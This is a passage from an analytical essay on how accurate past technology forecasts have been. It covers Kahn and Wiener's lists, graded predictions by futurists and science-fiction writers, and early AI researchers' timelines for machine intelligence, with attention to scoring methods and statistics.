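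The inference from the second list to the first is weaker than the arithmetic suggests. Two people who sort 125 ideas into "very likely" and "less likely" may mean only that the first group is more likely on the whole. They may not have checked that every idea in it is more likely than every idea in the other group. The range of odds could also express how unsure they were about each bet. Still, the heading "very likely" suggests a high probability.

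The Brier score depends on the choice of reading. At 90 per cent confidence, with 45 per cent of the items coming true, the score is 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45. At 65 per cent confidence, it is 0.29. Giving every item a 50 per cent chance would have scored 0.25, which is better than either.

But the 100 items are not independent. Several assumed that governments would keep spending heavily on space, nuclear technology and weapons, and they failed together when governments did not. If outcomes within the list are as alike as those within the documents Mullins studied (r of about 0.1), the 100 items carry as much information as about nine independent ones. The probability of four or fewer hits in nine is about 0.001 if each forecast had a 90 per cent chance of coming true, as on Muehlhauser's reading, and about 0.17 if each had a 65 per cent chance, as on the milder one. The charge of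 overconfidence therefore holds on Muehlhauser's reading but is unproven on the milder one. If the 25 near misses that Hines found count as hits, the success rate rises to 74 per cent, which is above the 65 per cent expected on the milder reading.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-led Open Philanthropy, accepts that the two men were overconfident but draws a different lesson. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he distinguishes claiming too much certainty from being unable to make interesting predictions that have a reasonable chance of coming true. He finds only the first fault in the record. Past forecasters, he notes, often got 40 to 50 per cent of their interesting predictions right and looked foolish mainly because they had presented them so confidently. Few people in the 1960s put numbers on their doubts, and he suspects that the norms of the time discouraged it.

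The distinction is sound, and it matters to anyone using an old forecast. A reader can correct for overconfidence by trusting every item less, but can't correct for a forecaster's inability to tell likely developments from unlikely ones. Kahn and Wiener's own lists can be used to test whether they could do that. About 45 of the 100 "very likely" innovations passed. Of the 25 less likely ones, none had clearly happened by 2000, though about twelve should have if each had an even chance. The nearest was the conception and nurturing of foetuses in a laboratory. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, but no laboratory could grow an embryo for more than a few days.

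Kahn and Wiener were too confident about both lists, but they still put the items in the right order. It is less clear how much credit they deserve for that. Seeing that video recorders were more likely than room-temperature superconductors may not have taken much insight, and Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same items.

### Why the computing items did well

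Albright attributes the 80 per cent to steady trends. Forecasters in 1967 could already see that computing and communication technology had been getting more capable and cheaper for years. This made more complex uses possible and experiments cheaper. More people could then learn the technology and contribute to it, which kept trends such as Moore's law going.

The evidence is mostly against the idea that the computing items passed because they were vague. Muehlhauser notes that the judges agreed most on items with a plain meaning, such as direct satellite broadcasts, and least on ambiguous ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Under Albright's rule, a vague item that divides the judges will usually fail, because the eight ratings must add up to no more than 16, so another judge's "Bingo" has to offset each "Not Yet".

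Some of the items were also easy because informed people already expected them. RAND's automation panel had forecast electronic links between shops and banks, automatic libraries and household robots three years earlier. In *Predicting the market evolution of computers*, Schnaars and Carvalho (2004) review what people published about computers from the mid-1940s to 1964. They find that experts before 1950 failed to foresee how computers would change people's lives, but later experts did not. They also describe computers as an unequivocal market success by 1964, so predicting in 1967 that business would rely on them was not bold.

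Nine of the ten computing hits in the table also had a working forerunner in 1967, so Kahn and Wiener were mostly predicting that existing machines would become cheap and common. Sony had sold a home video recorder since 1965, doctors carried pagers, offices had used Xerox's plain-paper copiers since 1960, and a commercial satellite was relaying calls across the Atlantic. The exception was direct broadcasting to homes, because satellites were still too weak.

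But an early start cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the worst failures had one too. In 1962 the United States used a nuclear explosive to dig a crater nearly 400 metres wide in the Nevada desert, as a test of the method for construction, and in 1967 it announced a missile defence system. Albright's judges put both technologies among the bottom four. Neither became steadily cheaper, and both depended on government decisions, whereas a firm could buy a copier or a computer without anyone else's agreement.

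The computing forecasts therefore probably did better because they started from working products, which falling costs then brought to millions of buyers. The weaker results for automation fit this explanation, since cheaper chips alone did not give robots hands that could stack shelves or clean a kitchen. Albright devised the explanation after seeing the scores, but Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti, also found that computing forecasts did better.

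### Other scored lists, and futurists who graded themselves

Rantanen reports that in 1996 Japan's Science and Technology Agency assessed the government's own Delphi surveys and counted 26 per cent of 588 topics from the 1970–71 survey as realised, and 21 per cent of 549 topics from the 1976 survey. American futurists who graded their own work reported rates more than twice as high.

Edward Cornish, a former president of the World Future Society, reviewed 34 forecasts thirty years after they appeared in a 1967 issue of *The Futurist*. He counted 23 hits and 11 misses, a hit rate of 68 per cent, according to *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (Hines, 2009). With so few forecasts, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 51 to 81 per cent. Cornish was also judging a magazine he had edited for most of its existence.

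Hines did something similar with 107 forecasts for 2025, from a book he had written in the 1990s with Joseph Coates and John Mahaffie for 18 sponsoring organisations. He rated 71 of them (66 per cent) "on track", 24 as needing a boost, 8 as coming soon and 4 as already happening. His 66 per cent is partly a new forecast, because he was guessing, about 16 years before the deadline, which events would happen. It therefore measures something different from Cornish's 68 per cent, which was based on events that had happened, although Hines remarked how close the two figures were.

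Now that 2025 has passed, some of those ratings look generous. Hines considered a global currency, harvesting Antarctic icebergs, universal online voting in the advanced nations and fuel cells as a predominant source of power all to be on track, but none of these happened. He gave the same rating to a forecast that energy use per person in rich countries would fall to 66 per cent of its 1990 level, though he conceded that this would not happen if trends at the time continued. Other ratings held up well, including those for machine translation and for artificial intelligence as an aid to professionals. He marked down a forecast that world population would reach 8.4 billion, which was only about 0.2 billion too high.

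Hines asked other members of the Association of Professional Futurists to score the same list, and more than a dozen did. On a five-point scale, their average was 3.42 and his was 4.05. The gap was widest for the two forecasts about managing the planet, which he scored at 4.50 and they scored at 3.04. They scored higher than he did only on automation and information technology, by 0.12. The lowest marks on his scale were for forecasts that were coming true too soon, and he thought several of the computing forecasts were.

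This is the cleanest measure of how self-grading affects scores, since different graders applied the same scale to the same forecasts. It may understate the effect, because the colleagues were also futurists and had an interest in the profession's reputation. Hines attributes much of the difference to words such as "widespread" and "routine", which readers can interpret differently. An author who remembers what he meant and would like to have been right will tend to choose the interpretation that makes his forecast correct. When Hines graded Kahn and Wiener's list, he was deliberately strict, and his figure fell to 49 per cent.

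Hines also reports that Kurzweil, grading his own predictions, claimed that 78 per cent were exactly right and 3 per cent were wrong. The software engineer Dan Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 per cent.

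## Popular futurists and science-fiction writers

Judgements of popular forecasters often differ as widely as the two scores for Kurzweil. In 2022 Karnofsky concluded that the record of three science-fiction writers was fine, based on a study he had commissioned from Arb Research. Luu graded a group of well-known futurists the same year and concluded that their record was poor. Much of the disagreement arises because the two reviews covered different people and used different rules.

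### Three writers and their non-fiction

Karnofsky wanted to know how seriously to take forecasts about advanced AI, so he looked for earlier authors who had thought about comparable technology but were not famous for being right about it. He chose the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because he remembered the phrase and looked up who they were. Hindsight may still bias this choice, since fiction with absurd-looking technology is less likely to become a classic, but it is much fairer than choosing people for their successful predictions.

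Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and left out their fiction. It searched the files for wording typical of predictions, read through them for others, and dropped any predictions unrelated to technology. Contractors helped to score the rest on Arb's three-grade scale, whose middle grade was "ambiguous or near miss". Arb also recorded whether each prediction was about what a technology could do or how it would affect the economy or culture.

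Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. The study is therefore a better measure of whether the predictions came true than of when.

The difficulty rating ran from 1 to 5. A prediction scored 1 if its content was already generally known, 2 if experts agreed on it and 3 if it was speculative but in line with a trend. It scored 4 if it was "above trend, or oddly detailed" and 5 if it was "prescient, no trend to go off". The table gives Karnofsky's figures for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The percentages exclude ambiguous cases and near misses, which are counted in the last row.

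| | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions | 23 of 52 (44%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| Technical capability only | 11 of 15 (73%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Difficulty 4 or 5 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Difficult, technical and dated | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | 0 of 1 |
| Ambiguous or near miss | 14 | 48 | 7 |

All three were better at predicting what machines would be able to do than how this would affect the economy and culture. Together they were right on 51 per cent of the technical predictions and 35 per cent of the economic and cultural ones. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p of about 0.002 if the predictions are independent). The BBC's *World's Fair* (2014) describes the same pattern in one of Asimov's essays, where he often got the technology right but overestimated how much people would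 want it. Three-dimensional television existed by 2014, for example, but the BBC had just suspended its own 3-D programmes for lack of interest.

The difficulty ratings are less trustworthy. Asimov and Clarke were right more often on the difficult predictions than on the easier ones, where they scored 42 and 45 per cent. This could be chance, since the samples are small, but hindsight may also have affected the ratings. The graders knew what had happened, and people seldom call a failed prediction "prescient". The ratings were also unstable. Clarke predicted in 1964 that people would be able to contact friends anywhere on earth without knowing where they were. Arb first rated this prediction as difficult and later lowered the rating to 3, a change Karnofsky disagrees with.

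Karnofsky found Asimov quite impressive, Clarke harder to judge but solid, and Heinlein unserious and inaccurate. In Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) writes more cautiously that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

### Telephones, robots and computers

Many of Asimov's predictions for specific years come from a single newspaper essay, *Visit to the World's Fair of 2014* (Asimov, 1964), in which he imagined a fair fifty years after the one then open in New York. The table gives a lenient and a strict verdict on some of his predictions and some by the other two writers. The lenient verdict requires only that the general idea was right, while the strict one requires every part of the prediction to be true.

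| Prediction | What happened | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov, for 2014: telephone screens that show callers, documents and pages of books | Smartphones did all of this | Hit | Hit |
| Asimov, for 2014: direct dialling to anywhere on earth, even Antarctica | Possible | Hit | Hit |
| Asimov, for 2014: robots exist but are "neither common nor very good" | Over a million in factories and millions of robot vacuum cleaners, but no capable general-purpose robot | Hit | Cannot be scored |
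| Asimov, for 2014: much effort goes into vehicles with "robot-brains" | Google and several carmakers were testing them | Hit | Hit |
| Asimov, for 2014: all high-school students become proficient in binary arithmetic and computer languages | Only a minority did | Miss | Miss |
| Clarke, 1964, for about 2014: people can do business from Tahiti as well as from London | Possible for much office work | Hit | Partly |
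| Clarke, 1949, for 1983: robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" | Two American landers had worked there | Miss | Miss |
| Heinlein, about 1950, for 2000: a telephone that fits in a handbag, and a house telephone that records messages, answers simple inquiries and transmits pictures | Mobile phones and answering machines were common, video telephones were not | Hit | Miss |
| Heinlein, about 1950, for 2000: an "electronic brain" controls all aircraft across a continent | Computers assisted, but people directed the traffic | Ambiguous | Miss |

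The screen telephone prediction deserves some of its fame. Visitors to the 1964 fair could already make video calls from booths, so seeing the caller was hardly new. But a three-minute video call from Washington to New York cost 16 dollars, and using the screen to read books and documents went well beyond what the booths offered.

Asimov's remarks about robots are less original than they look. Gizmodo's *Asimov's 2014 Predictions Were Shockingly Conservative For 1964* traces nearly everything in his 1964 essay to popular sources of the time. General Motors had exhibited automated highways in 1939, and a newspaper comic strip had shown a robot housemaid in 1959. Asimov expected only a large, clumsy robot housemaid as a fairground exhibit. Gizmodo attributes his high score to toning down what others promised. That is a fair point about his originality, but knowing which popular expectations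 to tone down is also a forecasting skill.

One of Heinlein's better predictions, from a list reprinted by Gizmodo, was that people would carry telephones in their handbags. In the same list he predicted that medicine would conquer cancer, tooth decay and the common cold. Elsewhere he wrote that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the cold, so one of his two predictions about it had to be right. Several of his other correct predictions were that something probably impossible, such as time travel, would not happen.

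Reviewers can also be generous without noticing. Scientific American (2014) credited Asimov with foreseeing the widespread use of nuclear power and household robots that do a single job. Asimov had written that nuclear fission would supply well over half of humanity's power, whereas in 2014 it supplied about a tenth of the world's electricity. His robot housemaid was a general-purpose machine that could tidy, clean and operate appliances.

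### Futurists from Wikipedia's list

Luu was also preparing to judge present-day forecasts about humanity's long-term problems. Most people who make such forecasts have no track record yet, so he asked whether their methods had worked for earlier futurists. He took his futurists from a Wikipedia list to avoid cherry-picking, and left out those with few predictions to grade, such as Stephen Hawking.

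Luu graded each prediction as written. If it had two parts joined by "and", both had to be true. Like Mullins, he did not count statements that something "may" happen, and he skipped many that merely continued an obvious trend.

| Futurist | Book | Luu's result |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick Dixon, business speaker | *Futurewise* (1998) | 8 of 79 (10%) |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | *Visions* (1997) | 3% |
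| Gerard O'Neill, physicist | *2081* and *The Technology Edge* (1980s) | About 0%, from few predictions |
| Jacque Fresco, designer | *Looking Forward* (1969) | No hits found among the few that had come due |
| Alvin Toffler, writer | *Future Shock* (1970) | Mostly too vague to score |
| John Naisbitt, consultant | *Megatrends* (1982) | Mostly too vague to score |

These percentages are imprecise. Luu writes that Kaku's 3 per cent would be 6 per cent if one half-right prediction received full credit, which implies that Kaku scored half a point on about 17 predictions. One success in 17 is compatible with a true success rate as high as 29 per cent. Luu read only part of *Visions* and stopped grading *Futurewise* after its introduction and one full chapter, though he skimmed the rest and found it no more accurate.

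Some of the misses are also close. Kaku expected that by 2020 people would talk to their appliances and get answers. Luu marks this wrong because Kaku implied that it would be universal, but calls the direction "pretty good". Dixon expected thousands of amateurs to broadcast from garages and bedrooms to small audiences. Luu marks that wrong because far more people did so than Dixon imagined. Yet he counts Dixon's prediction that digital cameras would rival film by 2020 as correct, although they did so many years earlier. Scoring all such underestimates the same way would change Dixon's score by a point or two, and it would still be poor.

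Most of the failed predictions were far off. Kaku expected microprocessors to cost a tenth of a cent by 2020. Dixon expected speech recognition to make typing obsolete by 2008 and untraceable online payments to end income tax as we know it by 2020.

### The errors Luu found

Luu blames several habits for these results. One is explaining everything by a few big ideas. Kaku expected microprocessors to become obsolete by 2020 but optical fibres to survive, because he regarded only the fibres as "quantum" devices. Another is a superficial grasp of the subject, which Luu calls "cocktail party" understanding. Dixon argued that calls would become so cheap that telephone companies would stop tracking them individually. But recording who called whom takes far less data than carrying the conversation, so tracking would not have been the main expense.

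Several futurists also treated growth curves as certain, or assumed they knew what a curve implied. Dixon correctly predicted that telephone lines would become cheaper, and concluded that most households in rich countries would have several numbers by 2005. Households bought mobile phones instead, although he had also predicted that those would spread.

Fresco treated computers as a solution to almost every problem. In 1969 he thought a crash programme of automation could give Americans $100,000 a year within a decade, in return for three hours' work a week over five years. He based many of his other predictions on the assumption that people would come to share his values, but offered no evidence that they would.

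The last habit is failing to learn from mistakes. Luu finds that poor forecasters remember their hits and change the dates of their failed predictions, whereas good ones criticise their own predictions harshly. O'Neill doesn't fit this explanation well, because he wrote more than any of the others about why earlier futurists had failed. He concluded that they had underestimated spaceflight, then overcorrected by predicting many space colonies by about 2010.

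Luu identified these habits after he knew which predictions had failed, so his list is a plausible explanation that his review did not test. It gains some support from Tetlock's research on expert forecasts, which also found that people who apply one big idea to everything forecast badly. Luu had written nearly all of the review before he read Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, and the two men studied very different kinds of prediction.

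### How vagueness protects a reputation

Toffler and Naisbitt avoided low scores because they rarely wrote anything that could turn out to be wrong. In *Future Shock*, Toffler uses "the people of the future" to describe people in 1970 for whom commuting, travelling and moving house "have become second nature". His description would remain true even if nobody else ever lived this way, although it sounds like a forecast that everyone soon will.

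Naisbitt claimed to detect trends by analysing more than two million articles from local newspapers. One of his more specific conclusions was that new information technologies would first serve old industrial tasks and then gradually lead to new activities and products. He named no technology or date, so readers can find a confirming example in almost any decade. Luu thinks the conclusion is false in general but concedes that one could argue either way.

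When a prediction is vague, its author can claim success whenever something similar happens, and critics can never prove it failed. The Tofflers' website credited them with predicting the break-up of the Soviet Union. The closest passage Luu found is a warning that rapid change was straining governments and societies, with unrest in Berlin, New York, Turin, Tokyo, Washington and Chicago as evidence. The same passage would have fit equally well if American cities had broken away from the United States instead.

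Making many predictions has a similar effect. An author who is right 4 per cent of the time will have 20 successes after 500 predictions, enough to fill a publicity page, and few readers will look up the other 480.

The two writers did badly when they were specific. Toffler expected people to colonise the oceans "long before" 2000. He also presented rising travel speeds as part of an accelerating trend, but airliners today fly no faster than they did in 1970. In the part of *Megatrends* he read, Luu found one checkable prediction, that by 2000 a home computer with a printer, monitor and modem would cost about as much as a household's telephone, radio, recorder and television did in 1982. He marks it wrong based on a quick search that put the older equipment at about $300, or $535 in 2000 money. A colour television alone often cost more than $300 in 1982, so the prediction may have been nearly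 right.

Luu thinks Naisbitt, though vague, was more accurate than most of the others about the general direction of change, especially the shift from an industrial to an information society. But Luu warns that it is much easier to make a vague prediction sound roughly correct than to make a precise one that comes true.

### People who knew the subject

Nobody on the Wikipedia list did well, so Luu looked elsewhere for accurate forecasters to compare with those on the list. He chose the accurate ones from memory, which he admits may have biased the comparison.

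The programmer Steve Yegge, who worked at Amazon, made nine predictions in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years. Luu scores them at 4.5 out of 9, or between 7 and 8 with credit for getting the direction right. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his public bets. He mostly bets against other people's rash claims, so his record shows good judgement about which bets to accept but gives little idea of what the future will be like.

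Luu is most impressed by Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, who wrote several memos about the future of computing, including Bill Gates's "The Internet Tidal Wave" (1995). They foresaw that the web browser could become a platform for other software, more important than any operating system, and so weaken Windows. Luu attributes their foresight to detailed technical knowledge, long discussions among people who had it, and the information available to a large software company.

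The evidence for this explanation is weak. The memos contain no timelines, so Luu judges them by their overall vision, although he considers that kind of reading too loose to give Naisbitt a score. He also chose Microsoft knowing that it had prospered. Its rivals Novell, IBM and Sun employed plenty of experts too, but Luu describes their leadership as much less effective. Knowledge did not always help even at Microsoft, where Steve Ballmer, a later chief executive, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would gain a significant share of the market.

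Selection bias is less of a concern with Yegge, because he kept making accurate predictions after Luu first noticed him. A proper test would have people grade documents from a random sample of technology companies without knowing which companies succeeded. Until someone runs such a test, detailed knowledge looks useful for forecasting but clearly not sufficient.

### Is the record fine or poor?

Karnofsky and Luu disagree very little about what happened, though Kurzweil is the only futurist both discuss. Nobody disputes that flat screens replaced bulky televisions or that no one lives on the moon. Disputes over individual grades usually concern what the author meant. For example, Heinlein claimed in 1950 that interplanetary travel was "waiting at your front door — C.O.D." (quoted in Wright, *Robert Heinlein's Famous Predictions*). Arb took this to mean commercial travel and marked it wrong.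 A reader objected that Heinlein meant only that the technology would be available once somebody paid for it. Arb offered readers five dollars for each spreadsheet cell they persuaded it to change, and Luu counts this checking in the study's favour.

Karnofsky and Luu differ much more in how strictly they score. Karnofsky leaves the whole middle category out of his percentages. Luu would leave out only the ambiguous cases, since "a near miss is still a miss". The published figures don't separate near misses from ambiguous cases, but if the whole category counted as misses, the scores would be 35 per cent for Asimov, 40 per cent for Clarke and 28 per cent for Heinlein. Luu acknowledges that the three writers still score well above the futurists he assessed.

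Luu also objects to some of the hits. Arb gave full marks to a passage in which Asimov asks questions about computers in professional sport, and to another that says computers "may well" foster human creativity. Luu would score neither. He also wouldn't score Clarke's best-known remark about medicine, quoted by Big Issue. Clarke told the BBC in 1964 that "one day we may have brain surgeons in Edinburgh" operating on distant patients. Surgeons have since operated across continents, but the remark could never have been proved wrong. Luu would also reject hits such as Asimov's prediction that the consequences of pollution would become more apparent, because the trend was already under way.

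These objections would have to apply to most of the hits to bring the writers down to Dixon's level. Even if every near miss counted as wrong, a grader would have to reject about 107 of Clarke's 129 hits, 18 of Asimov's 23 and 14 of Heinlein's 19 to reduce their scores to 10 per cent. Luu gives examples but does not count the affected hits, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown. Yegge is the only forecaster Luu scores under both standards, and the lenient one raises Yegge's score from 50 per cent to about 80.

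The two also disagree about what hit rate is impressive. Karnofsky concedes that he has no benchmark. He considers half right impressive for Asimov because the predictions seem detailed and far from obvious to him, and he invites readers to judge the examples for themselves. Luu considers which predictions came true, and argues that a forecaster deserves no credit for boldness if only the safe predictions succeed. Asimov does reasonably well by that standard, since the screen telephone was one of his hits, but Heinlein doesn't, because only one of his 17 difficult predictions succeeded.

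Karnofsky and Luu disagree less than they seem to, because they have different purposes. Karnofsky wants to show that long-range prediction is not hopeless, and he argues that even a forecast as likely to be right as Asimov's were would deserve attention if its subject were important enough. A hit rate of 40 per cent is more than enough to support that argument. Luu is looking for methods worth copying and finds none among the futurists he graded.

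Luu is right that the Arb percentages do not show how far to trust a precise, dated forecast, because most of the predictions behind them were neither precise nor dated. The closest comparison is the three writers' 18 difficult, technical and dated predictions, of which 11 were right. With so few predictions, the true rate could be anywhere from 36 to 83 per cent, and that range does not account for the graders already knowing the outcomes when they decided which predictions were difficult.

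## AI researchers predicting their own field

Luu thought detailed knowledge of a subject probably helps people forecast it. In 1960 nobody knew more about machine intelligence than the few researchers trying to create it, yet their best-known predictions were decades too early. A larger group of less famous researchers, who gave dates when asked, came much closer.

### Four predictions for 1968

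Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had helped to write some of the first programs that proved theorems in logic and played chess. On 14 November 1957 Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America, and the text appeared as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They predicted that within ten years:

1. a digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition";
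2. a computer would discover and prove "an important new mathematical theorem";
3. a computer would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value";
4. most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

The deadline was 1968, counting from publication, and Mullins's 30 per cent margin would extend it to 1971. None of the four predicted events had happened by then.

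In 1968 the strongest chess programs were still well below master level, according to Boys Who Cried AI's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, 29 years after the predicted date. It won a match but not the title, which is open only to people, so a generous grader could say that the prediction's exception for rules barring computers applied. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess expert who had read about the program behind the prediction and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess". Knowing chess was apparently more useful for judging this prediction than knowing about AI.

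The prediction that a computer would discover and prove an important theorem came true 28 years late on a lenient reading and 58 years late on a strict one. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, but few mathematicians would call it important. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which is unquestionably important. A strict grader might object that Riemann had stated it in 1859, so the machine did not discover it. But in the same month an OpenAI system both found and proved roughly how many operations a standard circuit needs to compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, as Maier (2026) describes in *The FFT Is Not Optimal*.

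Computers were already composing music in 1957, so whether the music prediction came true depends on which critics have to like the music. In the 1990s a program by the composer David Cope imitated Bach well enough to fool concert audiences, although some critics disliked its music once they knew a program had written it. The psychology prediction has not come true. Many theories of memory and problem-solving describe the mind as a processor of information, but most theories of personality, emotion or social behaviour do not.

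Decades later, a philosopher asked Simon for the source of the chess prediction. Simon (1998) replied that the predictions had nothing to do with the Turing test and advised him to read the whole article. The rest of the article is bolder than its list of predictions. *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) quotes a passage saying that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", which sets no date by which the prediction could be judged wrong.

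### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Many writers date this to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, so the deadline was 1980 or, counting from the reprint, 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced this and other famous predictions to their original sources and doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same paragraph, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, driving earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services.

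This context changes less than Muehlhauser suggests, because comparative advantage depends on relative productivity. If a machine does accounts a hundred times as fast as a person but lays bricks only twice as fast, a firm with only a few machines gains most by using them for accounts and hiring people to lay bricks. Simon could therefore expect people to keep their jobs and still believe that machines would be able to do all of them.

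A better reason for doubt is that Simon may have imagined a different machine for each job rather than one with general intelligence. The prediction fails on that reading too, because even in late 2026, when AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, no machine can do everything a plumber or a nurse does.

### Minsky, Good and Moravec

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his generation's lifetime. Under Mullins's rules, the word "may" makes the prediction unscorable. Minsky was 33 at the time and died in 2016, before any machine had surpassed humans in general intelligence.

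In 1967 he was more definite, writing that he was "convinced" that within a generation few "compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, this was due between 1992 and 1997, and it was false then. A lenient grader could accept it now, about thirty years late, since AI writes software, translates, and proves theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades.

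Minsky may never have made his most notorious prediction. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in Life magazine that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent much time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or taken out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

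Minsky's recollection isn't fully reliable either. He later said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest evidence Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that view dates from 1981. A grader should leave the Life quotation out of Minsky's record, but leaving it out doesn't show that he was cautious in 1970.

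The mathematician I. J. Good publicly revised his predicted dates for advanced AI. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he chose 1978 for a machine that would set off an explosion of scientific progress. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an "ultraintelligent" machine, far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would exist by 2000. By 1970 his estimate for that machine was 1994, give or take ten years, which was 24 years away, compared with the 20 years he had given for a useful artificial brain in 1959.

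Hans Moravec, a roboticist, gave later dates. In *Mind Children* (1988) he expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, so that prediction is not due until 2038. In *Robot* (1999) he predicted that general-purpose robots with about the intelligence of a lizard would arrive by 2010, and that each decade would then bring a smarter generation until robots matched people in about 2040. He based these dates on the growth of computing power. The first generation was late. The robots that people could buy for their homes in 2010 mostly did one job, such as vacuuming.

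The table also includes Turing's 1950 prediction that in about fifty years a computer would fool an average questioner 30 per cent of the time in a five-minute conversation.

| Prediction | Due | Fulfilled | What a grader has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: machine fools 30% of questioners | 2000 | 2014 or 2024 | Whether a program may pose as a foreign child, as the 2014 one did |
| Simon and Newell, 1958: chess champion | 1968 | 1997 | Whether beating the champion is enough |
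| Simon and Newell, 1958: new theorem | 1968 | 1996 or 2026 | How important it must be, and who must think of it |
| Simon and Newell, 1958: music | 1968 | 1990s, on a lenient reading | Which critics, and whether they know the composer is a machine |
| Simon and Newell, 1958: psychology | 1968 | Has not happened | What counts as a statement about programs |
| Simon, 1960: any human work | 1980 | Has not happened | Whether one machine must do it all |
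| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | Has not happened | How far it must surpass people |
| Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" | 1992–97 | 2020s, on a lenient reading | How long a generation is, and how many gaps are "few" |
| Moravec, 1988: human-level robots common | 2038 | Still open | How common |
| Moravec, 1999: general-purpose robots | 2010 | Late | How many jobs a robot must be able to do |

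Under a strict reading, none of the nine predictions that have come due came true on time. Five have since come true, at least loosely, so the researchers were better at judging what machines could eventually do than when. In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser reported the same impression of futurists generally, and added that educated opinion at the time usually underestimated what was possible. But these predictions are famous largely because they were bold, so they can't show how well AI researchers in general forecast their field.

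### Two surveys from the early 1970s

The first known survey to ask when human-level AI would arrive dates from 1972. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. He published little about the method, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

About 27 per cent of respondents expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years. Another 32 per cent expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent thought they would take longer than that. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, gives the median answer as 50 years, or 2022, which is further ahead than the 30 to 40 years typical of later surveys. But people apparently had only five options, and anyone who believed in 35 years may have had to round up to 50. If the answers between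 20 and 50 years were really spread evenly, the median would be:

20 + 30 × (50 − 27) ÷ 32 ≈ 42 years

That points to 2014. Either date compares well with the famous predictions. If a grader judges the AI systems of late 2026 equal to an adult in intellectual work, they arrived 54 years after the poll, and both medians fall within a 30 per cent margin. If the machine must also match an adult's physical skills, no such machine exists yet, and the largest group of respondents is right so far.

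The poll is a limited test of skill because "more than fifty years" has no upper limit, which makes it easy to get right, and nobody seems to have asked respondents how confident they were. Some researchers may also have had reasons to prefer distant dates. In June 1972 Michie brought ten men together on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence, and they decided to postpone action until the machines were more capable. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, argues that their claim that it was too early to speculate was disingenuous and partly motivated by threats to their funding. Her evidence concerns the meeting, not the poll, but it suggests that researchers could benefit from caution as well as from hype.

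*Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) reports the other survey, which asked AI experts about hypothetical products that AI might make possible. The four researchers, two from Lockheed and two from the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), described each product and used the Delphi method to ask when it would exist as a prototype, when it would be on sale, and whether its uses were desirable.

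Asking for two dates improved on RAND's questionnaire, because a technology can be demonstrated decades before the public can use it. An experimental car drove itself for most of a journey from Munich to Denmark in 1995, but passengers could not hail a driverless taxi until 2020. Researchers demonstrated automatic translation from Russian in 1954, decades before it was good enough for everyday use. A forecaster who gives only one date can be judged right or 25 years off, depending on which event the grader picks. The experts also started from a cautious view of the field, with Firschein and colleagues describing machines as "still remote" from intelligence as complex as human thought.

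### Is AI always twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of such forecasts as a group. Two researchers working for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the median response to a survey.

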